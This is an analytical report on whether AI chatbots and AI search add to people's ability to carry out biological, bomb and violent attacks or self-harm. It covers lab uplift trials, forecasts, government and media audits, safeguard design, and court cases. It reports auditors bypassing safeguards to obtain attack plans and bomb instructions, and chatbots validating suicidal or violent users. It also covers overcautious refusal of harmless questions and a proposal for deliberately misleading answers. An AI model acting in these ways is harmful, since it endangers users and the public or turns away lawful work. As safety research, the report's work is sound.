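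On the first attempt, one of the five internet users and three of the five ChatGPT users finished. If ChatGPT made no difference, a gap at least this large favoring ChatGPT would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. After a second attempt, three internet users and four ChatGPT users had finished, and a chemical test confirmed the product for two people in the internet group and three in the ChatGPT group. The staff helped anyone who got stuck, which probably narrowed the gap.

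With so few people, the observations are more useful than the totals. In preparatory sessions, volunteers had used a version of ChatGPT with vision and speech features, which the researchers expected to suit beginners. Many found it distracting and went back to text. It also repeatedly told people to press a red button that their machines didn't have. The o1 model mostly avoided such mistakes, but its long answers slowed people down, and a forum post or a manual might have been quicker.

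Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest that a refusal to explain how to operate specific laboratory equipment might work as a safeguard by adding friction at the bench. They also propose a rule of thumb for the size of such studies, based on how persistent an attacker is. If an attacker has only a 1% chance of giving up after each failure, the group with a model should have at least 100 people, because someone that persistent could benefit from help that works only once in a hundred tries.

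They described their results as consistent with uplift but too few to establish it. *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research* (2025), a Los Alamos National Laboratory newsletter item published five months earlier, less carefully presented the findings as showing ways that AI can improve novices' ability to carry out complex biological experiments.

The British government has also run laboratory studies but has published few details. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, novices in the institute's internal studies could succeed at hard laboratory tasks when they had a language model, and those who used it more were more likely to succeed. The institute gives no success rates and mentions no control group, so the novices might have succeeded with YouTube instead of a model. Those who were making progress may also have used the model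 more because they had more to ask about. In the Massachusetts trial, heavier use didn't clearly predict success.

The institute reports that non-experts with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). This is another large gain on a written task, and it doesn't show that the same people could have carried out the protocols they wrote.

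### Waiting for a trial of newer models

As of early December 2026, no published trial seems to have put novices in a laboratory with 2026 models. The newer evidence is about the models themselves. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, introduces a test of 100 routine tasks that involve interpreting raw experimental data. GPT-6 Astra did better on it than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Chan and colleagues cite a finding that current models can accurately guide a user through recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA. Both suggest the advice has improved, but neither measures what novices do with it.

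Trials are too slow to keep up with the models. The Massachusetts trial took four people more than a year to prepare, and four new frontier models came out while it was running, according to an account that its co-author Luca Righetti wrote for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The trial's $1.9 million cost was less of a problem, since Righetti puts the cost of one well-known set of biology test questions at $2.9 million. He recommends running such trials about twice a year to check whether the quicker tests can be trusted.

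He points out that this schedule works only if a company can tighten its safeguards after releasing a model. For an open-weight model, trial results that arrive a year later come too late.

### What forecasters expected

While the trial was under way, Active Site asked the Forecasting Research Institute to collect predictions of its results. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions). The table gives the median forecast of how many novices would complete the core tasks.

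| | Internet only | With models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' median forecasts fell between those of the other two groups. All three groups overestimated how well novices would do, and all expected models to help. The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, though the comparison is noisy because there were only 17 of them.

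The virologists seem to have predicted the models' effect better than the overall success rate. Their median forecasts imply that models would make success about 1.3 times as likely, close to the trial's pooled estimate of 1.4. The superforecasters' medians imply a doubling, and the whole sample's medians imply slightly more. Dividing one median by another is crude, but the results suggest that the virologists mainly overestimated beginners' abilities rather than how much chatbots would help them.

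Parry and colleagues also asked the forecasters for the probability that humans would cause a major disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. An outbreak counted as major if it killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. The median answer was 0.3%. Three months later, 65 of the forecasters answered again, knowing the trial's results. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell to 0.2%.

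That change is modest compared with the forecasters' initial disagreement. In the original survey, the middle half of the estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. The range narrowed considerably in the second survey, but by then the forecasters had seen each other's answers as well as the trial's results, so they may have agreed more partly because they copied each other.

Forecasters saw laboratory skill as only one of the obstacles to causing an outbreak. When Parry and colleagues asked them to imagine a later trial in which 25% of people with models succeeded and 5% of people without, their median estimate of the risk of a major outbreak rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. They therefore expected a fivefold increase in novices' success to slightly more than double the risk. If half of the novices succeeded, the median was 1.3%. Presumably the forecasters thought that few people want to cause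 an outbreak, or that other steps would still stop most of those who do. Their estimates also include accidents, which may have little to do with novices' abilities.

After learning the results, the forecasters expected 7% of people with models to complete the core tasks if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. These predictions may be too low, because the forecasters had just learned that they had overestimated the 2025 models and may have overcorrected. Parry and colleagues note that models have been improving on benchmarks faster than most forecasters expected. The later finding that poor advice was part of the problem in 2025 is another reason to expect a larger change.

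### Novices or trained people?

Some people who work on biosecurity think these trials should test trained people rather than novices. Someone with training knows what to ask a model and can often tell when the answer is wrong, so trained people will probably benefit from a new model before novices do. If a company waits for novices to succeed before it strengthens its safeguards, trained people may already have had dangerous help for some time. Past attacks also give reason to worry about trained people. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995 and also tried to make biological weapons, had members with graduate degrees in science. A senior researcher in American biodefence probably sent the anthrax letters of 2001.

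The reply is that there are far more novices. Suppose one person in a million would kill on a huge scale if they could, whether or not they have training in biology. There would then be 300 such people among 300 million Americans, but an expected 0.2 among the about 200,000 who have a doctorate in biology. The two groups would pose the same danger only if each trained person were 1,500 times as likely to succeed.

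Such a ratio is impossible on the trial's core tasks. About 6% of novices completed them, so even an expert who never failed would be only 17 times as likely to succeed. But a real attack involves more than those tasks. If it had three independent stages, each as hard for novices as the core tasks, an expert who never failed would be about 4,900 times as likely as a novice to complete all three. As in Sandberg and Nelson's risk-chain model, the ratio depends largely on the number of hard steps, which these trials did not measure.

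The comparison also leaves out people in between, such as those with a first degree in biology. They far outnumber people with a doctorate, and they may know enough to use a model well but not enough to succeed without one. Half of the participants in Massachusetts came from biological fields, but the trial excluded anyone with real bench experience, so it provides little evidence about this group.

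Trials with trained people would be harder to run. Their skills vary more than novices' do, from recent graduates to professors with 20 years at the bench, so chance differences between small groups could hide the effect of a model. One solution is a crossover design, in which each expert does one task with a model and a different task of similar difficulty without it. Half start with the model and half without, so that practice and tiredness affect both conditions equally. Each expert's performance with the model can then be compared with their own performance without it. METR's account recommends that researchers begin piloting studies of experts now, and Active Site has named PhD students as a group it could test. So far, the evidence that models help trained biologists with dangerous work comes from written plans rather than laboratory work.

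## Audits of deployed chatbots and AI search

Several of the uplift trials gave people a model with its safeguards switched off. Auditors instead pose as customers and test the version customers get, which has its safeguards on. In 2026, auditors repeatedly obtained attack plans or weapon instructions from leading chatbots, in the most serious cases by bypassing the safeguards. These tests are good evidence that safeguards fail against people who keep trying, but much weaker evidence of how many people give up after a refusal, or of how much more a chatbot gives people than a search engine would.

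### How safeguards put friction back

Chatbot companies can add obstacles at several points, beginning with training. In trained refusal, developers reward a model for declining examples of harmful requests, and the model learns to decline similar requests, including ones nobody thought to list. But it generalises imperfectly, so it may answer a request that it would decline if the wording were different.

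Filters are separate programs that check what the user typed (an input filter) or what the model wrote (an output filter). In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested both kinds at Anthropic with 10,000 computer-generated attempts to get round a model's safeguards. The filters reduced the share of attempts that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. Output filters are especially useful when a model can search the web, because they check the finished answer wherever the information came from. They work less well when a user gathers a plan in pieces that each look harmless.

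A developer can also delete documents on a dangerous topic before training, so that the model never learns it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this with biological threats. The models still lacked this knowledge after a good deal of further training on the subject, and they were no worse at unrelated tasks. But they could use the missing information when researchers gave it to them, as a web search would. Removing a topic from training data therefore does little to keep public information from a model that can read the web. The model depends on a search index again, though, so pages that the search company has removed or demoted become harder for it to find too.

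Account suspension happens after a user has already misused a chatbot. Commercial developers told the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, that they monitor how people use their models after release, and one said it restricts users who break its policies. Some companies also refer users to the police. A suspended user loses the chatbot's help on every topic, including help finding information online, but can open another account or switch to a competitor.

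With vetted access, a company offers its least restricted model only to people whose identity and work it has checked. This keeps out anonymous beginners but probably not trained insiders, and a trained insider probably sent the anthrax letters of 2001.

### Four attack plans in under 12 hours

In spring 2026 GAO investigators covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes two scenarios: a homemade bomb meant to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. According to Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026), GAO assigned the chatbots to the scenarios at random and identified them only by letter in its results, so its summary does not show which chatbot produced which plan.

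All four chatbots produced a plan with specific targets, locations, timing and methods, each in less than 12 hours. The investigators triggered safeguards every time. The chatbots refused requests or removed information, or the companies suspended accounts, but the investigators got past these obstacles with common techniques.

So the safeguards detected the problem but did not prevent it. Detection still helps, because a refusal slows the user down and a suspension alerts the company. But the investigators were paid to continue, and GAO did not measure how many ordinary people would have stopped at the first refusal. In Prichard's decoy experiments, about 15% to 53% of the men who would otherwise have tried to enter a pornography site turned back after a single warning. Nobody knows whether a chatbot's refusal has a similar effect on someone with a passing interest in violence.

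GAO checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, so calling a plan "feasible" is an informed opinion that it could work. Because there was only one plan per chatbot, the tests show that a determined user can succeed, but not how often.

GAO acknowledged that the information was not new, but said the chatbots had turned it into viable plans "within hours, rather than weeks or months". GAO measured the hours but appears to have estimated the weeks or months, because its summary describes no second team that attempted the same plans with only a search engine. It also cautioned that the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience.

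The controlled trials give some reason to doubt the longer figure. In Gupta and colleagues' trial, people with only a search engine had six hours to plan an attack, and for three of the four kinds of weapon their plans were not materially worse than those of people with a model. OpenAI's 2024 trial found no time saved. However, Gupta and colleagues gave their participants a scenario and a profile of the attacker, and OpenAI used a much older model. GAO could have settled this for its own scenarios by giving a second team a browser with the AI features turned off.

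*Washington just caught 4 AI chatbots planning terror attacks* (Nick Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes Senator Maggie Hassan as saying that unless Congress acts, someone will eventually use AI to plan and carry out a major attack. She may be right, but the GAO tests can't show how likely that is, or whether the attacker would have failed without AI.

### A bomb that worked

In April 2026, BBC reporters used publicly available techniques to bypass the safeguards on several chatbots, including versions of Grok and Gemini, and obtained instructions for a pipe bomb. The BBC went further than GAO by having licensed specialists build one and detonate it at a controlled site. Gareth Collett, a former head of bomb disposal in the British army, called the instructions credible, according to bdnews24.com's *BBC safety probe finds AI chatbots give bomb-making instructions* (2026). The BBC has not published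 its methods for bypassing the safeguards, according to Reporteri's *AI Chatbots Gave BBC Bomb-Making Instructions* (2026).

The explosion rules out the possibility that chatbots give out only convincing nonsense, but it doesn't show how a beginner would have fared. A specialist can correct a small mistake in the instructions without noticing, and knows how to avoid being killed when following the correct parts. Nearly all the novices in the Massachusetts laboratory trial failed at the core tasks. A pipe bomb is much simpler than a virus, so novices would presumably fail less often at making one, but the BBC's test can't show how much less often.

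It also can't show how much the chatbots added. A specialist could probably have built a working device from one of the manuals already in libraries in the 1990s.

Faisal (2026) reports in *BBC Investigation* that most of the models refused when the BBC tried the same techniques again four months later. In October, researchers at FAR.AI, an AI safety company, used similar public techniques and obtained detailed instructions from many models, again including versions of Grok and Gemini. The companies had apparently blocked particular techniques without fixing the underlying weakness.

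Even so, after the repairs, a technique copied from an old forum post may no longer work, and finding a new one takes time and some understanding. That probably stops some impulsive people, though not anyone who follows the subject.

Google told the BBC that the model it had tested was no longer available and that the latest updates block known techniques. Developers had responded similarly to earlier tests involving biological weapons. According to the Global Network on Extremism and Technology (GNET), they said that many of those tests used older models and that the answers would not meaningfully increase an untrained person's ability to cause harm. The point about older models is fair, but FAR.AI's results suggest that a newer model is not necessarily safe. Neither the companies nor the auditors can establish how much uplift, or added ability to cause harm, a chatbot provides just by reading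 its answers.

Governments also test safeguards with the companies' cooperation, which lets them find out why a safeguard failed. In preparation for GPT-5, OpenAI gave the UK AI Security Institute prototypes of its safeguards and versions of its models without safeguards, according to CyberScoop. Covert testers can't explain a failure this way, but they test the product the public uses, and the company can't prepare for the test.

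### Do ordinary users run into safeguards?

In late 2025, researchers from CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested ten chatbots by posing as 13-year-old boys interested in violent attacks. Eight of the chatbots gave help in more than half of their responses, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. The exceptions were Claude and Snapchat's My AI. Only Claude consistently discouraged the user, doing so in 76% of responses. The Irish Examiner's *‘Happy (and safe) shooting!’* reports that ChatGPT helped in 61% of cases.

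The wide differences between products matter because a person who tries several is limited only by the most permissive one. The stricter products may still make a difference to a teenager who has only one such app on his phone.

Answers counted as "help" also vary widely in their value to an attacker. In one case, ChatGPT gave campus maps of a high school to a user who had expressed an interest in school violence. Anyone could find the maps with an ordinary search. The greater worry is that ChatGPT supplied them after the user expressed that interest, whereas a librarian who had heard the same thing would have refused.

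In a trial of novices on biology tasks, Zhang and colleagues found that 89.6% of participants with access to models gave no indication of difficulty getting past safeguards. They drew the harsher conclusion that current safeguards barely reduce dangerous use in realistic situations.

The figure can't support that much. It appears to come from software that classified participants' written comments, so someone who met a refusal, reworded the question and didn't mention the refusal would count as having had no difficulty. The paper's abstract instead describes participants as having "reported little difficulty", but not complaining about a safeguard is different from reporting that it was easy to get around. Many of the tasks were also biology test questions, which might not have triggered any safeguard.

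It is also unclear how many people the percentage is based on. The trial had 57 participants, but no total of 57 or fewer fits all five percentages of this kind that Zhang and colleagues report. A total of 77 fits all five, so they may have counted some people more than once.

The models date from mid-2025, and only 11% of participants used Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had released under stricter safety rules. The result is therefore weak evidence about the strongest safeguards of the time, and weaker still about those of late 2026. It is consistent with the audit of ten chatbots, in which most products helped more often than not.

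### AI search

AI search gives a written answer even to people who may only have wanted a list of links. In the audit by the Center for Countering Digital Hate and CNN, Perplexity, an AI search service, helped the supposed attackers in 100% of its responses, more than any other product. This may be because companies have less reason to train a product to refuse when they design it to find and summarise web pages. But a single product can't show whether AI search is generally more permissive than other chatbots.

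Common Sense Media, an American organisation that rates media for families, ran the largest recent audit of AI search, with more than 2,600 tests of Google's AI Overview and AI Mode. AI Overview puts a summary above the ordinary results, and AI Mode is a chatbot in a separate tab. The testers used accounts for children aged 11 and 15 with SafeSearch on. AI Overview missed 29% of explicit statements about suicide and half of the indirect ones, according to *Google's AI search features pose 'unacceptable risk' to children, new report finds* (Grabenstein, 2026).

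One tester wrote about no longer needing an email account "after im gone" and asked how to give their mother access. AI Overview explained how. An ordinary search engine might well have listed pages with the same instructions, so this case doesn't clearly show that AI made things worse. Another tester boasted of going three days without sleep, and AI Overview replied with enthusiasm. Here the AI did add something harmful, because an ordinary search engine would have returned only a list of links.

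AI Mode did better than AI Overview. When a child's account mentioned substance abuse, AI Mode offered a hotline or medical referral 77% of the time, while AI Overview did so 63% of the time. Other products built on Google's Gemini models directed children at risk of self-harm to a trusted adult or counsellor more consistently than either. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media concluded that Google already had the technology to do better. He suggested that the company may use a cheaper model for its default search feature, but said his organisation did not know.

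Google objected that the queries were ambiguous and contrived, and said it could not reproduce many of the responses. The objection that the queries were contrived is reasonable, since difficult test queries can't show how often children get such answers in normal use. But Common Sense Media found that the features often gave different answers to the same query, so a response that Google could not reproduce may still have been real. This inconsistency also reduces friction, since a user who gets a safe answer can ask again and may get an unsafe one.

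Google does not let users turn off AI Overview. They can choose a filter that shows only links, but not until the summary has appeared. A person in distress is unlikely to look for that filter.

AI search can also pass on harmful material it finds. In *The Rising Threat to Emerging AI-Powered Search Engines*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested seven AI search services with queries based on 100 malicious websites, such as phishing sites that steal passwords. They classed 47% of the responses as risky, and 34% cited the harmful content directly. These rates don't apply to ordinary searches, because the researchers chose queries that would lead to malicious sites. Phishing sites also pose a different danger from weapon manuals. But the study shows that a service can retrieve a page and repeat its contents without checking whether the page is safe.

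Entering a site's address also raised the risk, while asking in natural language lowered it. So for this kind of danger, a beginner who types a whole question may be somewhat safer than someone who asks for a particular page.

None of these audits compares a chatbot with an ordinary search engine on the same questions. Auditors could do this fairly easily by giving a set of dangerous and harmless questions to a chatbot, an AI search service and a search engine that shows only links. They would need to record whether the information appeared, but also how many steps it took to find, how much of the material was wrong, and what a beginner still had to work out, because a search engine would often score well on the first measure alone. Trials with an internet-only control group come closest, but they measure what people produce over hours of paid work, not what the products offer someone who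 is about to give up.

### The cost of refusing lawful questions

A company could pass most of these audits by refusing far more often, but it would turn away many people with legitimate questions. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2024) measures this with 250 safe questions that sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a computer program that has stopped responding. With its standard instructions, Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, refused 38% of them outright.

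More careful filters do much better. Those that Sharma and colleagues tested raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points. But almost all users are harmless, so even a small error rate affects many of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people send a chatbot ten million questions a day and 100 come from people planning serious harm. A filter that caught 95 of those 100 and wrongly stopped 0.38% of the rest would refuse about 38,000 lawful questions, or about 400 for each dangerous one it caught.

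Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much trouble each refusal causes and how much harm it prevents. Most of the 38,000 could reword the question or use a search engine and lose a few minutes, and so could the 95. Delaying one dangerous request seems worth 400 small annoyances if the filter covers only weapons that can kill thousands, but probably not if it covers anything to do with knives or medicines.

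Luo and colleagues ran into the same problem when they built a tool to protect users of AI search. It dealt with about 83% of the high-risk responses but also labelled about 34% of harmless web addresses as malicious, an error rate that would drive users away from a search engine.

Vetted access spares some professionals these mistakes but requires paperwork. It does less for farmers, students or novelists, who may have a good reason to ask but no institution to vouch for them.

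Zhang and colleagues suggest that misleading answers may deter people better than refusals. A refusal reveals that a safeguard is at work, so a determined person looks for another route, whereas a plausible wrong answer wastes that person's time. The same argument supports hidden friction. But the chatbot would also mislead harmless people it had misjudged, and a wrong answer about chemicals can injure someone. Their trial compared people working with and without models, so it didn't test whether false answers deter people better than refusals.

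### Models that anyone can download

Most of these safeguards depend on the developer running the model. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can leave out the filters and train away the refusals, and has no account for the developer to suspend. The main exception is removing dangerous topics from the training data, because the downloaded model also lacks that knowledge. But the user can supply it by giving the model the relevant documents.

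The safeguards on closed models therefore matter most while those models are well ahead of open-weight ones. In early December 2026, the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on general benchmarks. If the gap was similar in the spring, then by late summer anyone could have downloaded a rough equivalent of the models that GAO and the BBC tested. At about that time, the BBC found that most companies had blocked its techniques.

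Three months is short, but a general benchmark doesn't measure how well a model helps with weapons. Most novices who used the open-weight Kimi K3 in Reflection AI's trial still scored zero. The largest open-weight models also need more memory than an ordinary home computer has, so many people use them through a hosting company, which can add filters and keep records. The remaining barriers are technical skill and expensive hardware, which should deter casual users more than organised groups.

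Open-weight models also change what an audit of a closed chatbot can show. If a free model without safeguards will answer a question, ChatGPT's refusal to answer it has little effect on anyone who knows about that model. But many people don't know about it, and most will use whatever is already on their phone.

### Information that is already public

Companies often defend a chatbot's answer by saying that the information is on the internet anyway. California has written a version of this defence into law. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025), known as SB 53, requires large AI developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. These include the risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in a single incident by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The law's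 definition of catastrophic risk excludes information in a model's output that is publicly accessible in a "substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model (a large general-purpose AI model).

The scope of the exclusion depends on what counts as similar. If a court compared the output with public sources fact by fact, the exclusion could cover most of a chatbot's output about a well-documented weapon. If it compared the whole answer, the exclusion would be much narrower, because no website contains a plan fitted to one user's budget, skills and location. The friction argument supports the second reading, because a chatbot saves users the work of finding and combining the facts. Under that reading, a diagnosis of a user's failed experiment would hardly ever qualify as public.

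The exclusion would probably not have decided the GAO or BBC cases. Their plans involved conventional explosives, firearms and a drone, which the law's provision on expert help doesn't cover, regardless of the information's age.

The law avoids one problem in measuring marginal risk by counting only public sources other than foundation models. A developer therefore can't excuse its model's answer by showing that a rival's model would have given the same one. This rule will become harder to apply as AI generates more web pages.

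## Case reports: attacks and self-harm in which a chatbot was consulted

In these cases, whether the person would have found the information without a chatbot, and how much later, matters more than whether it was already public. In the attacks that police have described so far, a search engine would probably have given the attacker the same facts within hours or days. But in the lawsuits over self-harm, the families complain mainly about encouragement during long conversations, which a list of links does not provide.

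### How attackers used the internet before chatbots

*Terrorist Use of the Internet by the Numbers* (Gill, Corner and colleagues, 2017) examined 223 people who were convicted of terrorism in British courts or died carrying out an attack in Britain between 1990 and 2014. It relied mainly on press reports.

| Online activity | Share of offenders |
|---|---|
| Any activity linked to radicalisation or planning | 61% |
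| Learned about some aspect of what they intended to do | 54% |
| Prepared for an attack with online resources | 32% |
| Overcame a hurdle in planning an attack | 10% |
| Chose a target after online research | 9% |

These figures are probably too low, because the researchers counted an activity as absent whenever their sources didn't mention it. From 2012 on, 76% of offenders had learned something online, but the number of offenders per year had not risen much. Terrorists seem to have taken up the internet along with everyone else.

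They used the internet most for difficult tasks. Among people who plotted an attack, those who chose bombs had 3.3 times the odds of having learned online. People who learned online also had 4.4 times the odds of having dealt with fellow extremists in person, so the internet added to human help more than it replaced it. The paper is inconsistent about whether people acting alone relied on it more. According to the main text, lone actors were more likely to learn online, but according to the abstract, members of a cell were.

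One of the examples of overcoming a hurdle is the 2007 attempt to bomb London and Glasgow, whose perpetrators had researched bomb-making online. Kenney (2008), in *Organizational Learning and Islamic Militancy*, uses the same attacks as an example of incompetence. The attackers included medical doctors, and their research got them as far as an attempt, but they couldn't build a simple explosive device.

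Kenney, a political scientist, interviewed 88 people in Britain and Spain, including militants, police and intelligence officials. In *Beyond the Internet* (2010), he concluded that the internet spreads technical knowledge well but practical skill badly.

Even the technical information in online bomb manuals was often wrong. Kenney spent most of a day reviewing manuals with an explosives expert, who estimated that four or five recipes were "rubbish" for every one that worked. A beginner could not tell which recipes worked, and anyone with enough expertise to tell would have little need for the manual. Kenney acknowledged that this was a small sample and that a few attackers had succeeded with downloaded instructions, reportedly including the Casablanca bombers of 2003. He described the destructive power of such bombs as limited, but the Casablanca attacks killed 45 people.

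Practice can make up for bad instructions, but it takes time. *Organizational Learning and Islamic Militancy* (Kenney, National Institute of Justice, 2010) describes a dilemma for militants, who need to test bombs and fire weapons to become competent but risk exposing themselves to the police when they do.

A chatbot can't replace hands-on practice, though a good one might filter out bad information and explain why a test failed. An attacker who got only facts from it would mostly have saved time.

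### Las Vegas

On January 1, 2025, Matthew Livelsberger, a serving US Army Special Forces soldier, shot himself in a rented Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas, just before explosives in the back went off. Nobody else died. Seven people had minor injuries and the hotel had almost no damage, according to the Associated Press's *Man who exploded Tesla Cybertruck outside Trump hotel used ChatGPT* (2025). The police department later reported six injured.

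Police released the questions he had asked ChatGPT. According to Scripps News' *Investigators*, they covered quantities of explosives, where to buy fireworks, whether a gunshot could set the explosives off, and how to buy a gun without giving personal details. OpenAI said that ChatGPT had "responded with information already publicly available on the internet" and had warned him against harmful or illegal activities.

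OpenAI's claim about public information seems right. The Verge's *Las Vegas police release ChatGPT logs from the suspect* (2025) reports that the queries still worked a week after the explosion, and that most search methods would have turned up the same information. Much of this information was about shops, products and state laws. Livelsberger asked his questions the day before he collected the truck, then drove for several more days before the attack. If ChatGPT had refused every question, he would probably have spent an evening finding the answers elsewhere.

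There is also little sign that the answers improved his bomb. He bought a different kind of exploding target than he thought. Investigators could not establish what ignited the explosives, so nobody knows whether the method he asked about worked. An official from the federal agency that investigates explosives said the blast could have been much worse.

The local sheriff, Kevin McMahill, said this was the first case he knew of in the United States of someone using ChatGPT to help build a device, according to The Star's *Las Vegas Cybertruck suspect used ChatGPT to plan blast, police say* (2025). Livelsberger's questions show that he consulted ChatGPT, but not that he would have built anything different without it. The Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Was AI a catalyst in the Cybertruck explosion?* (2025) found experts divided on whether ChatGPT's role in the plan was cause for concern.

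Investigators could have tested how much the chatbot added better than outsiders can. The Black Vault's *Las Vegas Police Release Full Report on Cybertruck Explosion* (2025) mentions that the police recovered both his internet searches and his chats from one of his phones. If he had searched for the same things before or after asking ChatGPT, that would show that the chatbot added little. But the police put his chatbot questions, rather than his searches, on slides for the press.

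### Palm Springs

On May 17, 2025, Guy Bartkus died when his bomb gutted a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. The FBI says the plotters used an AI chat program, but reports differ on which of them used it. Los Angeles Times (2025) describes Bartkus doing research three days before his alleged accomplice, Daniel Park, visited him, while Fox News says Park used a chatbot. A trial might have settled the question, but Park died in custody in June, according to Cliffipedia's *2025 Palm Springs fertility clinic bombing*. Press accounts don't name the program or quote its answers, so there is no company response to assess.

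The help Bartkus got from sources other than the chatbot is much better documented. Prosecutors accused Park of shipping him about 180 pounds of a chemical used in explosives and paying for another 90. *Seattle man charged with supplying explosive chemicals to bomber of Palm Springs* (Ding, Tucker and Offenhartz, 2025) reports that the two men had met in online forums and had experimented together in Bartkus's garage months before the attack. The FBI later found laboratory equipment there.

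This case looks much like those from before chatbots, in which the attackers also had a partner, a supply of materials and time to practise. Bomb-making instructions were easy to find long before 2025, so a chatbot that supplied the basics would have saved the men perhaps a day or two in a plot that lasted at least four months. The chatbot would have mattered more if they had used it to work out why an experiment had failed. The published evidence doesn't show that they did, but nobody has published the chats.

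### Later plots

Broekaert and Webber keep a database of attacks and plots in which people used AI for planning. Their *AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025* (2025) reports a notable rise that year. Uses included learning about explosives and security, visualizing the attack in advance, and getting step-by-step guidance in conversation. The cases listed in Black Eagle Group's *Intelligence Brief // THREAT-INTEL-2026-004* (2026) include a Manhattan bomb case from June 2025, in which the indictment also records ordinary web searches.

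Some recent cases involve violence that takes little technical knowledge. *17-Year-Old Used ChatGPT to Plot Family Massacre in Massachusetts* (Charles, 2026) reports that police arrested the teenager in August 2026 after a manhunt. Someone who plans to kill their own family already knows where the victims live and when they are asleep. A chatbot might still affect such a plan by making it seem reasonable or by failing to object. The complaint about the Tumbler Ridge school shooting in Canada is that ChatGPT helped the shooter avoid detection, according to ABC News' *ChatGPT helped school shooter avoid detection as she plotted mass killing* (2026).

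CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* estimates that guns and a few types of bomb accounted for more than 80% of terrorist attacks in the past decade, and argues that groups often prefer simple methods because they are dependable. Kenney described what he called the "information costs" of terrorism, which are low for a shooting and much higher for making explosives. Easier access to information can't help much with a plot that needs little of it.

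A chatbot could make more difference to a plot with many parts. GNET reports that, in analysts' view, chat transcripts show users combining public information into a coherent plan, checking whether it is feasible and working out the order of the steps. The analysts thought this reduced uncertainty and raised confidence among people who already had some relevant background. A search engine doesn't do these things, so without a chatbot the planning could take weeks longer, or the person might never manage it. But a plotter can become more confident without becoming more capable, and may then act sooner on a bad plan and fail, or go ahead with a plan that doubt would have stopped.

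The best evidence that attackers use chatbots to solve practical problems comes from an armed group, not from lone individuals. In 2026 Juelich published interviews with members of a terrorist organisation who had used AI. Ingram's *The Handler Was the App* says they used it for bomb design, weapons troubleshooting, logistics and security, and that one commander described foreign instructors teaching workshops on it. Small Wars Journal (2026) summarises Juelich's report more cautiously, as evidence that AI may help such groups with planning and troubleshooting but little else so far. It also notes that Juelich acknowledged the limits of her research.

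If those accounts are accurate, the group got a kind of help that web pages rarely give. But it also had human instructors, and without a chatbot its members would presumably have taken a broken weapon to one of them. How long they waited would depend on how often an experienced person was available, which could be a serious constraint for a scattered group. The interviews can't show how often the chatbot's answer fixed the problem, and former fighters may not know.

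This use is more worrying than Livelsberger's because an organised group can try again after a failure and pass on what it learned. Even so, in May CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal of the US military academy at West Point, found only limited evidence that generative AI fundamentally changes terrorism.

### When a chatbot encourages

CTC Sentinel also discusses Jaswant Singh Chail, who had a crossbow when police arrested him at Windsor Castle on Christmas Day 2021. He had discussed with a chatbot his plan to assassinate Queen Elizabeth. He called the chatbot Sarai and regarded it as his girlfriend. At his sentencing, the court heard that when he told Sarai he was an assassin, it replied that it was impressed.

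Chail was looking for approval rather than a fact, so it makes little sense to ask how long he would have taken to find it with a search engine. A person might have given him the same approval, but he would have had to find someone willing and risk them calling the police. GNET suggests this kind of influence is also hard to undo. A chatbot reflects a user's own language and reasoning back to them, so they feel they came up with the resulting beliefs themselves, and a deradicalisation programme has no outside recruiter to discredit.

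Nobody can know what Chail would have done without Sarai, and he may have wanted a companion that agreed with him because he had already made up his mind. The lawsuits over self-harm raise the same problem, with far longer records of the conversations.

### Lawsuits over self-harm

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI in a San Francisco court that August. They allege that ChatGPT gave their son information about methods, but much of their complaint concerns his relationship with the chatbot. In their account, it validated his suicidal thoughts over several months, discouraged him from confiding in his mother and offered to draft a suicide note. By their count, ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, about six times as often as Adam did, though that total presumably includes messages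 that urged him to get help.

In November 2025, in its formal answer to the lawsuit brought by Adam Raine's parents, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused his death. It said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before he used it. It also said he had broken its terms of use, which required parental consent for users under 18 and prohibited bypassing safeguards. He had sometimes got past ChatGPT's refusals, which OpenAI considers misuse. His parents argue that the product was defective because a distressed teenager could get past its refusals so easily.

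Soon after the parents sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards work best in short exchanges and can become less reliable in long ones. A search engine, by contrast, shows much the same helpline box for the hundredth query as for the first, because it doesn't build up a relationship with the user over thousands of messages.

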